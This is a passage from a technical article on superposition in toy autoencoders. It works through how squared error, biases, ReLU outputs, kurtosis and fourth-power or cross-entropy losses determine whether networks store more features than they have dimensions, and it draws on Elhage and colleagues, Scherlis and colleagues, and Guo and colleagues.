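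$$L = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|Me_i - e_i\|^2 = \frac1n\,\|M-I\|_F^2 .$$

The same squared distance between M and the identity determined the average error for uncorrelated features. It is at least n − m because M has rank at most m, so

$$L \ge \frac{n-m}{n}.$$

The pseudoinverse readout, $V = (WW^\top)^{-1}W$, reaches this minimum for every full-rank W (one with m linearly independent rows). For three features in two neurons, the mean error is 1/3 for all three codes. The error is 1 on one input in three for the one-feature-per-neuron code, 1/2 on two inputs in three for the shared-neuron code, and 1/3 on every input for the triangle.

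The result also covers nonlinear encoders. Linda and Phil point out that an encoder that receives only n different inputs is equivalent to a list of n output vectors, and a linear map can produce any such list.

Random directions almost always have full rank, so they can also reach 1/2 in the example with 100 features. Linda and Phil's loss was higher, at 0.66, mainly because their readout weights could not change direction. The 100 random directions cover the 50 dimensions unevenly, so the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ range from roughly 0.2 to more than 5, whereas in a tight frame they would all be 2. The pseudoinverse corrects for this, but changing the gains of a tied readout does not. Linda and Phil blamed the single gain, because a feature in a crowded region should have a lower gain than an isolated one, but a direct calculation shows that choosing the best gain for each feature separately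 lowers the expected loss only from 0.664 to about 0.662.

### What gradient descent does with a tie

Linda and Phil trained linear autoencoders, without biases, on every possible input. They used four settings, all with two neurons so that they could plot the embedding vectors:

| Features n | Neurons m | Active features k | Runs with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
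| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

They looked for embedding vectors that were far from each other and from each other's negatives. With squared error, the vectors formed no consistent pattern. Their arrangement varied widely between runs, and two vectors were often almost identical. At k = 1, each of the three other losses they tried gave a recognisable pattern.

Twenty small networks are weak evidence on their own, but the proof predicts this outcome at k = 1. If every full-rank W can reach the minimum, the loss doesn't favour any one arrangement, so the result depends on the random starting weights.

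The loss leaves W free in two ways, one of which applies to linear autoencoders in general. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) point out in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix G and undoing this in the readout leaves M unchanged. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) therefore give exactly the same squared error as the 120-degree triangle, although the angles between them are 90, 135 and 135 degrees. Squared error does not constrain the angles seen in a plot of embedding vectors.

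With most data, this is the only freedom, because one m-dimensional subspace of feature space captures more of the data than any other, and minimising the loss selects it. When k = 1, however, the data has the same mean square along every direction in feature space, so every m-dimensional subspace gives the same loss. The loss then doesn't determine whether the model drops one feature or blends three together.

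### Adding a bias to the output

Linda and Phil's readout is a weighted sum with no constant term. If it can also add a constant to each estimate, the best constants are $b = (I - M)\,\mathbb{E}[f]$, a formula that Prieto and colleagues give for tied readouts. The network then only has to reproduce how the features deviate from their averages. Kunin and colleagues prove in general that a linear autoencoder with biases behaves like one without biases on data whose mean has been subtracted. A bias in the hidden layer adds nothing because the best output bias cancels it, as Plaut (2018) explains in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*.

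The effect on three features in two neurons is large. When exactly one feature is active, the three values always sum to 1, so they vary only within a plane, and two neurons can cover a plane. The one-feature-per-neuron code can now recover the dropped feature from the other two:

$$\hat f_3 = 1 - h_1 - h_2 .$$

The triangle becomes exact as well, with

$$\hat f_i = \tfrac13 + \tfrac23\,\langle w_i, h\rangle .$$

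This gives 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 for the active feature and 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 for the others. The shared-neuron code stays at 1/3, because features 1 and 2 still produce the same hidden vector and no constant can separate them.

The same reasoning works for any n and m with m < n. At k = 1, adding a bias lowers the minimum from (n − m)/n to (n − m − 1)/n. A full-rank W reaches the new minimum unless its row space, the set of all weighted sums of its rows, contains the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). The rows of a shared-neuron code add up to this vector, so a bias doesn't lower its loss. The sum of all the features, which is always 1, can already be computed from its neurons, so one of its dimensions already acts as a bias.

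A bias therefore puts the shared-neuron code at a disadvantage, but the one-feature-per-neuron code still ties with nearly every distributed code. The disadvantage is small in a wide layer because, as Linda and Phil note, a network without a bias can use one neuron to supply a constant. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the two losses are 0.49 and 0.50.

### Several active features

Linda and Phil correctly doubted that the tie would be exact for k above 1. They did not calculate the size of the difference, but the same method gives it.

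Without a bias, the loss depends on the features only through their average products, $C = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$. If the features are interchangeable, C has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else. Every direction in feature space that is perpendicular to the all-ones vector then has the same average square, α, and the all-ones direction has its own, λ. When exactly k features are active,

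$$\alpha = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{k^2}{n}.$$

At k = 1 both equal 1/n, and all embeddings tie. At k = 2 or more, λ is larger, so it pays to record the all-ones direction. Let t be the fraction of the all-ones vector's squared length that lies in the row space of W. With the best readout, the loss of a full-rank W is

$$L = (n-m-1)\,\alpha + \frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1-t)\,\alpha + t\lambda},$$

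which falls as t rises. Nothing else about the arrangement matters.

For three features, two neurons and two active features, α is 1/3 and λ is 4/3. The triangle's row space is orthogonal to the all-ones direction (t = 0) because its three vectors sum to zero. On the input (1, 1, 0), its best readout returns (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), which gives an error of 2/3 on every feature and a loss of 4/3. The one-feature-per-neuron code has t = 2/3. Its best estimate of the dropped feature is a third of the sum of the other two. This estimate is higher when the feature is off than when it is on, a problem Linda and Phil had noticed, but it still lowers the loss from 2/3 to 4/9. The shared-neuron code has t = 1 and the lowest loss, 1/3.

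The shared-neuron code wins the tie because its row space contains the all-ones vector, not because sharing a neuron is useful in itself. Any other code with this property does equally well. In a plane, a code has this property when the tips of its embedding vectors all lie on one straight line that misses the origin. The vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) meet this condition, and their loss is also 1/3. They have three different, overlapping directions, so they count as superposition under Linda and Phil's broad definition. Neuron 1 always has the value 2 in this code, so it acts as a bias.

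Adding a real bias removes the reason to do this:

| Setting (n = 3, m = 2) | One-feature-per-neuron | Shared-neuron | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active, no bias | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One active, bias | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two active, no bias | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Two active, bias | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Independent features of variance σ², bias | σ² | σ² | σ² |

A nonlinear encoder couldn't lower the minimum for larger k, because once the readout weights are fixed, the hidden vector that minimises squared error is a linear function of the features. If the number of active features varies, a case that Linda and Phil left open, only α and λ change, as long as the features stay interchangeable.

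These differences shrink quickly as the layer gets wider, because they concern only one direction out of n. With 100 features, 50 neurons, two active features and no bias, the loss is 0.990 for the best full-rank embeddings, 0.997 for the one-feature-per-neuron code and 1.010 for the worst. The formula also implies that in the runs with five features and two active, the five tips should lie on a line if training reached the minimum. Linda and Phil describe these results, under all four losses, only as "a bit wonky".

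### Unequal features

So far every feature has had the same variance and the same weight in the loss. Real features differ in both, which favours dropping some of them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. As Plaut summarises, keeping the m leading principal components gives the lowest squared reconstruction error of any linear compression to m numbers, and a linear autoencoder trained with squared error learns the same subspace. If the features are uncorrelated and have different variances, each principal component is a single feature. The best linear network then keeps the m features with the largest variances and drops the others.

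Even a small difference in variance breaks the tie. Suppose a network has two neurons, a readout with a bias, and three uncorrelated features with variances 1, 1 and 0.9. Dropping the third feature leaves an error of 0.90. The triangle, with its best readout, leaves an error of 0.96, the harmonic mean of the three variances. Sharing one neuron between the first two features leaves an error of 1.

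Unequal importance weights in the loss have the same effect, so the network should keep the m features with the largest product of importance and variance. Elhage and colleagues saw this in a linear network with 20 features and five dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The network learned the five most important features at every level of sparsity, because changing the sparsity scales every feature's variance by the same factor.

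Gradient descent doesn't get stuck in an intermediate arrangement either. Kunin and colleagues prove that, when the variances along the principal directions all differ, the gradient of the loss is zero only at subspaces spanned by m of those directions. Three uncorrelated features in two neurons have three such subspaces, one for each feature the network could drop. Only the one that drops the least variable feature is a minimum. The other two are saddle points, from which the loss falls as the network swaps a less variable feature for a more variable one. The triangle isn't one of these subspaces, so gradient descent moves away from it. But the gradient there shrinks as the variances get closer, so training on features with nearly equal variances may stop long before the network has dropped any of them.

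With an untied readout, this optimum determines which features the layer stores but not the angles between them. The dropped features must have zero embedding vectors, while the m stored features can have any linearly independent directions, including overlapping ones. A tied readout makes the stored directions perpendicular.

### No incentive, or an incentive against?

Linda and Phil claim that squared error gives a network no incentive to use superposition, though they don't claim that it always discourages it. If random starting weights produce overlapping directions, training may leave them in place. But if anything else in the experiment works against overlap, they expect the network to end up without superposition, because squared error does nothing to preserve it.

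Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit of an embedding as the lowest error that any embedding with perpendicular directions can reach, minus the lowest error that the embedding itself can reach. With a linear readout, a bias, and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the benefit is zero for every full-rank embedding, so there is no incentive for directions to overlap. With variances of 1, 1 and 0.9, the triangle's benefit is about −0.06, which is a small incentive against it.

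Outside a toy model, uncorrelated features rarely have exactly equal variance and importance, so mean squared error would usually at least slightly favour dropping the weakest ones in a linear network. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues concluded that it is never worthwhile for a linear model to represent more features than it has dimensions. That is correct for uncorrelated features, although representing more can sometimes do equally well. They observed such a tie when features were dense and equally important, and the networks represented them along arbitrary directions.

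The experiment that prompted Linda's investigation fits this picture, though only loosely. She was training networks to carry out more small computations, or circuits, than they had hidden neurons, with one or very few circuits in use on any input. She added noise to the inputs to imitate a layer in the middle of a larger network. She expected the noise to reduce the number of neurons per circuit, because fewer neurons would pass less noise on to the output. She expected the reduction to stop at several neurons per circuit, because the network would need that many to tell the circuits apart. The number fell past that point, close to the smallest possible, and the network gave up superposition.

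Linda reports this as background, without measurements, and the linear theory can't fully account for it. Suppose a linear autoencoder has one active feature and independent noise of variance τ² on every input. The best readout multiplies all its estimates by 1/(1 + nτ²), whatever the embedding, so the embeddings still tie. The pressure towards fewer neurons must therefore have come from something in her network that the linear model lacks, probably its nonlinear neurons. The linear result only helps to explain why squared error didn't counteract that pressure.

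The post's one other practical example comes from *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which examines a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The network's apparent advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs and vanished when the researchers removed it. This network also computes, so the example illustrates Linda and Phil's warning but doesn't test their theorem.

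No published reply seems to dispute their claim about linear networks, and the proof at k = 1 makes it hard to dispute. Their account of the 2022 experiments is more open to question. They say that Elhage and colleagues used a different effective loss because plain squared error didn't work. But Elhage and colleagues trained their linear and ReLU networks on the same importance-weighted squared error. Both kinds had a tied readout and a bias, but only the ReLU networks stored extra features in superposition.

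That comparison rules out the tied readout and the bias as sufficient causes, and linear theory gives the same result. With a bias, the triangle still has the same error as the one-feature-per-neuron code. At its optimum, a tied readout requires the rows of W to be perpendicular and of length 1, but every row space has such a basis. For equal variances, all three codes therefore still have the same error once their vectors have suitable lengths (√(2/3) for the triangle), which leaves the ReLU on the output as the remaining candidate.

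## Why does squared error produce superposition when the output passes through a ReLU?

A ReLU on the output removes negative cross-talk before the loss is computed. Suppose a feature is inactive, so its correct value is 0, and other features push its estimate to z. With a linear output, this adds z² to the squared error whatever the sign of z, but with a ReLU it adds z² only if z is positive. A network can therefore store extra features with little added error if their directions point away from each other, because most of the cross-talk is then negative.

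In this sense Linda and Phil are right that the 2022 network had a different effective loss. The loss formula was ordinary squared error, but for inactive features it penalised only positive inputs to the ReLU. Negative cross-talk still lowers the estimates of active features, so the advantage depends on features rarely being active together.

### The 2022 experiment

Elhage and colleagues compared two kinds of network, identical except for a ReLU on the output of one. Both minimised squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$, on features each active with probability p.

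With 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions, the ReLU network matched the linear one when every feature was always active, storing only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them. The less important features overlapped first, then the most important ones. The overlapping features initially formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and at greater sparsity they formed more complicated arrangements. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

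Splitting the loss by the number of active features, k, shows why sparsity matters:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{n} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} L_k .$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the average error for every possible set of k active features. When features are rare enough, the terms for k = 0 and k = 1 dominate. The k = 0 term only penalises positive biases. If feature i alone is active, at value t, the error is

$$I_i\big(t - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 t + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j\ne i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle w_i, w_j\rangle t + b_j\big)^2 .$$

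The first part of the loss measures how well the network recovers the active feature, and the second adds up false readings of the inactive ones. If all directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, the first part is zero and only positive inner products contribute to the second. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electrons on a sphere spread out as they repel each other. In the network, two features of equal importance repel each other only when their directions are less than 90 degrees apart.

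At most 2m directions in m dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and m opposite pairs reach that number. A ReLU network can therefore store twice as many features as it has dimensions and make no error on any input with a single active feature. A linear network without a bias, given n on/off features, has an average squared error of at least (n − m)/n on such inputs.

### Two features in one dimension

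The smallest example is two on/off features in one dimension, each active with probability p. If the features have opposite directions, W = (1, −1), the ReLU network makes an error only when both are active, which happens with probability p². It then outputs 0 for both, giving a squared error of 2, so the expected error is 2p².

The alternative is to store one feature exactly and drop the other. If the network always estimates the dropped feature as 0, the expected error is p, and opposite directions are better when p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues make this comparison but point out that a network with a bias can do better by estimating the dropped feature as its mean. The expected error is then p(1 − p), and opposite directions are better only when p is below 1/3.

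This second comparison includes a useful bias for only one of the two codes. With opposite directions, a hidden value of 0 means that either no feature is active or both are. Across these two cases, a small positive bias is a better guess than 0, and the best bias is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If the directions also become slightly shorter to compensate, opposite directions have the lower error for every p below 1/2.

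| Code | Expected error | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature, estimate it as 0 | p | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| Drop one feature, estimate it at its mean | p(1 − p) | 0.048 | 0.24 |
| Opposite directions, no bias | 2p² | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Opposite directions, best bias and length | 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.005 | 0.22 |

With a linear readout and a bias, storing two features in opposite directions gives the same error, p(1 − p), as dropping one of them. At p = 0.05, adding a ReLU cuts the error of the opposite pair to about a tenth of that value and leaves the error from dropping a feature unchanged.

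If the second feature has importance I and the first has importance 1, opposite directions without a bias have an error of (1 + I)p². Dropping the less important feature, and estimating it as 0, has an error of p times the smaller importance. Opposite directions are then better only when

$$p < \frac{\min(1, I)}{1+I}.$$

This gives p below 1/2 when the two features are equally important, and p below 1/11 when one is ten times as important as the other. The more the importances differ, the rarer the features must be for sharing a dimension to lower the loss.

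Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes in a phase diagram, which shows the arrangement that training reaches at each setting. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each point. The second feature was dropped, shared the dimension with the first, or occupied it alone, with fairly sharp boundaries between these outcomes. They also calculated the losses of the three corresponding codes. The best code changes abruptly where two of these losses cross.

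In a comment published alongside the 2022 experiments, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without a bias. He found a fourth arrangement missing from the calculated diagram. When both features are important and usually active, the best directions are identical, with W close to (1/√2, 1/√2). The network then estimates each feature as the average of the two, which is a reasonable guess if both are usually on. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, identical directions have an error of p/3 − p²/4, while opposite directions of length 1 have an error of p²/3, so identical directions are better when p is above 4/7. This is a shared-neuron code, so a ReLU output does not always favour superposition.

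McGrath also found that the best weights can move smoothly between arrangements as sparsity changes. This explains why the phase diagram is blurred where its three regions meet.

### Three features in two dimensions

With a ReLU, the 120-degree triangle recovers any single active feature exactly, but three equally active features cancel and give the same output as an empty input. If features are either 0 or 1, the squared error in that case is 3. When two features are active, the network outputs 1/2 for each, so the squared error is 1/2.

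Weighting these errors by their probabilities gives the expected error of the triangle without a bias:

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 + 3p^3 = \tfrac32\,p^2(1+p).$$

The model could use its two dimensions in two other natural ways. Storing two features exactly and estimating the third at its mean gives an error of p(1 − p). Giving one feature its own dimension and putting the other two in an opposite pair gives an error of 2p². All three errors equal 2/9 at p = 1/3, and the triangle has the lowest error whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is 0.0039, compared with 0.0050 for the opposite pair and 0.0475 for storing only two features. The triangle cannot represent the input with all three features active at all, but at this p that input occurs on average only once in 8,000 draws.

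Elhage and colleagues also calculated a phase diagram for three features in two dimensions, but they compared only codes that drop a feature or place two features in opposite directions. The diagram therefore leaves out the best arrangement when the features are equally important and sparse, although they note elsewhere that they would expect an equilateral triangle.

### Feature capacity

To describe larger networks, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies. They called this the feature's dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity:

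$$C_i = \frac{\langle w_i, w_i\rangle^2}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}.$$

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and a dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention. Each direction in the triangle has a squared inner product of 1 with itself and 1/4 with each of the other two, so its capacity is 1/(3/2) = 2/3.

Capacity resembles leverage but uses a tied readout instead of the best untied one. If features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity is its squared correlation with its tied linear estimate. Scherlis and colleagues prove that capacities add up to at most m, and that they reach m only if the features divide into mutually perpendicular groups that each cover their own dimensions evenly, in which case capacity equals leverage. For 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, the average leverage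 is 1/2 but the typical capacity is only about 1/3.

### From opposite pairs to polytopes

Elhage and colleagues used capacity to study a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they made the features rarer, the number of features per dimension didn't rise smoothly. It stayed near two over a wide range of sparsity because most features were in opposite pairs. Individual capacities clustered at a few fractions, each of which matched a regular arrangement:

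| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | None |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | None |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

The tetrahedron, triangle and opposite pair have no positive overlaps, so they recover any single active feature exactly. Of the three, the opposite pair packs the most features into each dimension. Any tighter arrangement must have some positive overlaps, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid them. This probably helps explain why opposite pairs were so common. The pentagon does have positive overlaps, and the negative bias that removes the resulting interference also makes small active values harder to recover, so the pentagon is worthwhile only when features are rare enough.

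A 30-dimensional network can combine many of these shapes by placing each in its own perpendicular set of dimensions. For example, five points in three dimensions can form a triangle and a pair of opposite points on a line perpendicular to it. Each of the three features in the triangle has capacity 2/3 and each of the two in the pair has capacity 1/2, for a total of 3. Features in different groups don't interfere with each other, so fewer features can interfere with any one estimate, and damaging combinations are less common.

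Making one feature different from the others distorts these shapes, and a large enough difference can replace them with another arrangement. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of five features, each active 5% of the time, and changed how often one of them was active. The other four directions moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing that feature and arranged the other four as two perpendicular opposite pairs.

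### When sharing lowers the loss in a quadratic network

The experiments with the ReLU network show that sparsity encourages sharing, but its loss is hard to minimise exactly. Scherlis and colleagues studied a network for which they could calculate the best arrangement. Its features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and it has to compute one number,

$$y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2 ,$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature i. Each of its m neurons squares its input, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a bias, $\hat y = \|Wf\|^2 + b$. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

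$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 .$$

The first sum measures errors in the features' own contributions, and the second measures cross-talk. The kurtosis, $\kappa = \mathbb{E}[f_i^4]$, is larger when more of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a normal distribution. A feature that is active with probability p, at values spread evenly on both sides of zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6.

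Kurtosis therefore determines how heavily a missing feature counts in the loss relative to cross-talk. For three equally important features and two neurons, with every $v_i = 1$, dropping one feature gives an error of κ − 1. The triangle, with its directions scaled to the best length, gives 3(κ − 1)/κ. Both errors are 2 at κ = 3, and the triangle's is lower only when κ > 3.

This threshold also explains how the quadratic result fits with the finding that squared error favors no particular code in linear networks. When κ = 3 and all importances are 1, the loss is $2\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the error of a tied linear autoencoder on uncorrelated features of equal variance, where all codes have the same error once their directions have the best lengths. Sparsity can't change this in a linear autoencoder, but it can change which arrangement is best in the quadratic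 network because squared error there also depends on fourth powers of the features.

The ReLU has an effect similar to that of high kurtosis. It reduces the loss from cross-talk by removing the negative part, whereas high kurtosis increases the relative loss from a missing feature. The exact kurtosis threshold of 3 applies to the quadratic model, not the ReLU autoencoder.

Scherlis and colleagues treat unequal importances as a problem of dividing up a limited resource. At the best arrangement, features with capacities between 0 and 1 must all have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little extra capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for each of them. Below κ = 3, each additional bit of capacity is worth more than the last, so every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. Above κ = 3, the benefit diminishes, and

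$$C_i = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa-3},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The number λ is whatever value makes the capacities add up to m. A feature with importance above λ gets its own dimension, and one with importance below 2λ/(κ − 1) gets nothing. Features that share dimensions therefore have importances within a factor of (κ − 1)/2 of each other. If they are active 20% of the time, κ is 9 and the factor is 4.

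Scherlis and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks with six features and three neurons. They tried quadratic activations, ReLUs and GELUs (a smooth function similar to the ReLU), and for the last two they replaced the squares in the target with the matching activation. When features were common, all three versions switched abruptly between dropping a feature and giving it a whole dimension, but when features were rare, they shared dimensions more gradually.

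### Many features and a wide range of widths

Small networks don't show what happens when the number of features n and the width m are both large. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 network on n = 10,000 equally important features. Each feature was active with the same small probability p and, when active, took a value between 0 and 2. They varied m and the average number of active features, k = np.

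In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. One group had directions of roughly equal length, and the other had directions with lengths close to zero. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As they widened the network, the near-zero group shrank until every feature had a direction of substantial length, which they call full representation. The network used superposition in both phases, because it always represented more than m features.

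To predict the transition, they assumed that r features have directions of equal length s and the same bias b, and that the network drops the other features. Calculating the loss then takes three steps.

1. A dropped feature costs its variance, because the best guess is its mean. With values spread evenly between 0 and 2, this is 4p/3 − p².
2. For a stored feature with value v, the estimate is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s^2 v + s^2\eta + b)$, where η is cross-talk. They treat η as normally distributed noise and give it the smallest variance that r directions in m dimensions allow, which is the variance for a tight frame. They then choose s and b to minimise the average error.
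3. They add up the errors of the r stored and n − r dropped features and choose the r that gives the smallest total.

The best bias in the second step is negative. Because nearly all features are inactive on any input, it has to be several times the typical size of the cross-talk. If k is large but much smaller than m, and r is much larger than m, the error per stored feature is roughly

$$\frac{2p^2 r}{3m}\,\log\frac1p .$$

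The cost of a stored feature therefore grows with the number of other stored features, while the cost of a dropped feature doesn't. Each additional stored feature also increases the cross-talk on all the others. With both effects included, the total loss is lowest at

$$r = \frac{m}{p\log(1/p)},$$

unless this exceeds n, in which case the network stores everything. Setting r = n gives the critical width

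$$m^* = k\log\frac nk .$$

For k = 50 and n = 10,000, the formula gives roughly 265. This is a rough estimate because the formula assumes that log(n/k) is large, and here it is only 5.3. For other distributions of feature values, the formula has an extra constant factor. Guo and colleagues found that the formula doesn't correctly predict how the critical width changes with the spread of those values.

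The critical width has the same form as the width that basis pursuit needs to recover sparse inputs. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used a compressed-sensing result to argue for a limit of this form. Guo and colleagues derived it by minimising the network's own loss. The critical width grows more slowly with k than the width that Garg and colleagues require for every allowed input, because training minimises the average loss and rare failures add little to that average.

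The trained networks matched most of the predictions. At k = 50, numerically minimising the full approximate loss gave a number of stored features and a loss close to the measured values. When Guo and colleagues varied k and divided each width by k log(n/k), the transitions coincided. Below the critical width, the loss fell slowly with m and grew in proportion to k. Above it, the loss fell roughly as 1/m and grew approximately as k². The predicted loss was slightly too high in wide networks, which they attribute to the networks' finite size. The simplified formula for r implies that the number of stored features per dimension is constant below the transition, but the measured number peaked near the transition.

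They then varied the features' frequencies according to a power law. Narrow networks stored the common features first and dropped the rarest, so representing every feature required a wider network. The total loss still fell. The simple theory predicted the need for a wider network but not the lower loss, because it gives every stored feature the same share of the dimensions. In the trained networks, common features had more leverage, so they received less cross-talk.

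### Which results depend on the small model?

Several outside researchers, including some at DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the main results of Elhage and colleagues, so the shapes are not an artifact of one implementation. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model, but they expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to be more general.

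The comparison with quadratic networks supports this caution. Scherlis and colleagues found that all the features sharing dimensions in those networks formed one large group rather than separate pairs or triangles, and that their capacities changed gradually with importance. Squaring makes the sign of an overlap irrelevant, so opposite directions have no advantage over identical ones. Scherlis and colleagues also point out that one large group ties the length of each direction to its capacity. This suits the quadratic loss but may be too restrictive for the ReLU autoencoder, where separate small groups can have different lengths.

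The quadratic theory and the ReLU autoencoder also differ in when features share a dimension. In the quadratic theory, with six features in three dimensions, a feature gets its own dimension at any sparsity if it is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others. In the ReLU autoencoder, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

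The regular shapes also depend on the data and training. Elhage and colleagues saw them most clearly when features were independent, equally important and equally sparse. Correlated features changed the arrangement. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who were part of that group, later reported that the shapes often became cleaner with longer training and when there were more features to represent. Networks with only two hidden dimensions were especially hard to train, so the researchers fitted each one several times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

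Guo and colleagues predicted the loss of networks with 10,000 features without assuming that the features form any particular shape. Their calculation uses only the typical size of the overlaps between features, which is about the same as for random directions when r is much larger than m. The tradeoff between dropping a feature and tolerating its cross-talk therefore holds at this scale whether or not the features form polytopes. They tested this only for the tied ReLU autoencoder with squared error, and they leave other architectures and losses open.

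## How do fourth-power, cross-entropy and other losses change the arrangement?

Under squared error, a ReLU encourages superposition by removing negative cross-talk before the loss penalises it. A loss can encourage superposition even in a purely linear network if it gives some kinds of error little weight. Different losses lead to different arrangements because they give little weight to different errors: fourth-power loss to small errors, binary cross-entropy to errors in the right direction, and softmax cross-entropy to errors that leave the correct output well ahead of the rest.

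### Powers above and below 2

Suppose one feature is active at a time and the readout is linear, with no bias. There are n possible inputs and n outputs, so the network makes n² errors, which are the entries of M − I. Their squares add up to at least n − m for every code. Squared error can't distinguish between codes that reach this minimum, but a higher power can, because it is lowest when the same total is spread over many small errors. For any power q above 2, the power-mean inequality gives

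$$\sum_{i,j} |e_{ij}|^q \;\ge\; n^2\left(\frac{n-m}{n^2}\right)^{q/2},$$

and the two sides are equal only if all n² errors have the same size.

With three features and two neurons, the squares of nine errors add up to 1. The one-feature-per-neuron code has a single error of 1, the shared-neuron code has four errors of 1/2, and the triangle has nine errors of 1/3. The losses below, summed over features and averaged over inputs, come from direct calculation and not from a published source:

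| Code | Power 1.5 | Power 2 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature-per-neuron | 0.33 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shared-neuron | 0.47 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Triangle | 0.58 | 1/3 | 1/27 |

The triangle achieves the lowest possible L4 loss. For powers below 2, dropping a feature beats the triangle, and no code can do better than its total of exactly 1. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a lower power makes it larger, so if no error exceeds 1, the total is at least the sum of squares, which is at least 1. If any error exceeds 1, that error alone pushes the total above 1.

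Fourth-power loss also favours overlap in larger layers, even when the directions are random. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the fourth-power loss is 0.50 for the one-feature-per-neuron code and 0.125 for the shared-neuron code. Random directions with a tied readout and a single gain have an expected loss of about 0.035. But the random code, with the same kind of readout, had the highest squared error of the three.

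Mathematicians have studied the related problem of choosing unit vectors to minimise the sum of $|\langle w_i, w_j\rangle|^q$ over all pairs. This sum is the cross-talk of a tied readout at gain 1. *The minimizers of the p-frame potential* (Xu and Xu, 2019) completed the solution for n = m + 1. When q is above 2, the best arrangement is a simplex, in which all the directions are equally far apart, as in the triangle and tetrahedron. When q is low, it is a set of perpendicular directions with one repeated, which is a shared-neuron code.

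In this problem the preference reverses at a power below 2. For three vectors in a plane, the triangle stays best down to a power of about 1.585. At power 2 it has less cross-talk than the shared-neuron code, 1.5 against 2, because the readout can't adjust its gain to make up the difference. For four vectors in three dimensions, there is an intermediate stage between powers of about 1.585 and 1.71, where the best arrangement is a triangle plus one vector perpendicular to it.

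*Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential* (2011) shows that if n is a multiple of m, repeated copies of a perpendicular set are best for every power below 2. As the power grows without limit, only the largest overlap matters. *Universal optimal configurations for the p-frame potentials* (2019) describes the arrangements that minimise this overlap. These arrangements, called Grassmannian frames, come closest to the Welch bound.

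### L4 loss spreads lines

Linda trained her bias-free linear autoencoders with L4 loss, using the same settings that had produced no consistent pattern under squared error. With one active feature, the embedding vectors now stayed away from each other and from each other's negatives. She had expected this because the fourth power, like squaring, ignores the sign of an error.

L4 loss therefore spreads out the lines through the vectors, regardless of which way each vector points along its line. With four features in two dimensions, lines 45 degrees apart give a loss of about 0.087. Two opposite pairs give 0.125, the same as the shared-neuron code. In the ReLU networks of 2022, by contrast, features often formed opposite pairs.

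The loss alone doesn't determine the angles in these plots, because an untied readout can undo any stretching of the embedding vectors. For three features, L4 loss requires only that the vectors add up to zero, after reversing some of them if necessary, so the lines through them don't have to be evenly spaced. The regular patterns must therefore also depend on the starting weights and the path gradient descent takes.

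### Binary cross-entropy and the missing bias

Binary cross-entropy depends mainly on the signs of the outputs, and the triangle gives every output the right sign. Each feature's readout is positive for its own direction and negative for the other two, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow.

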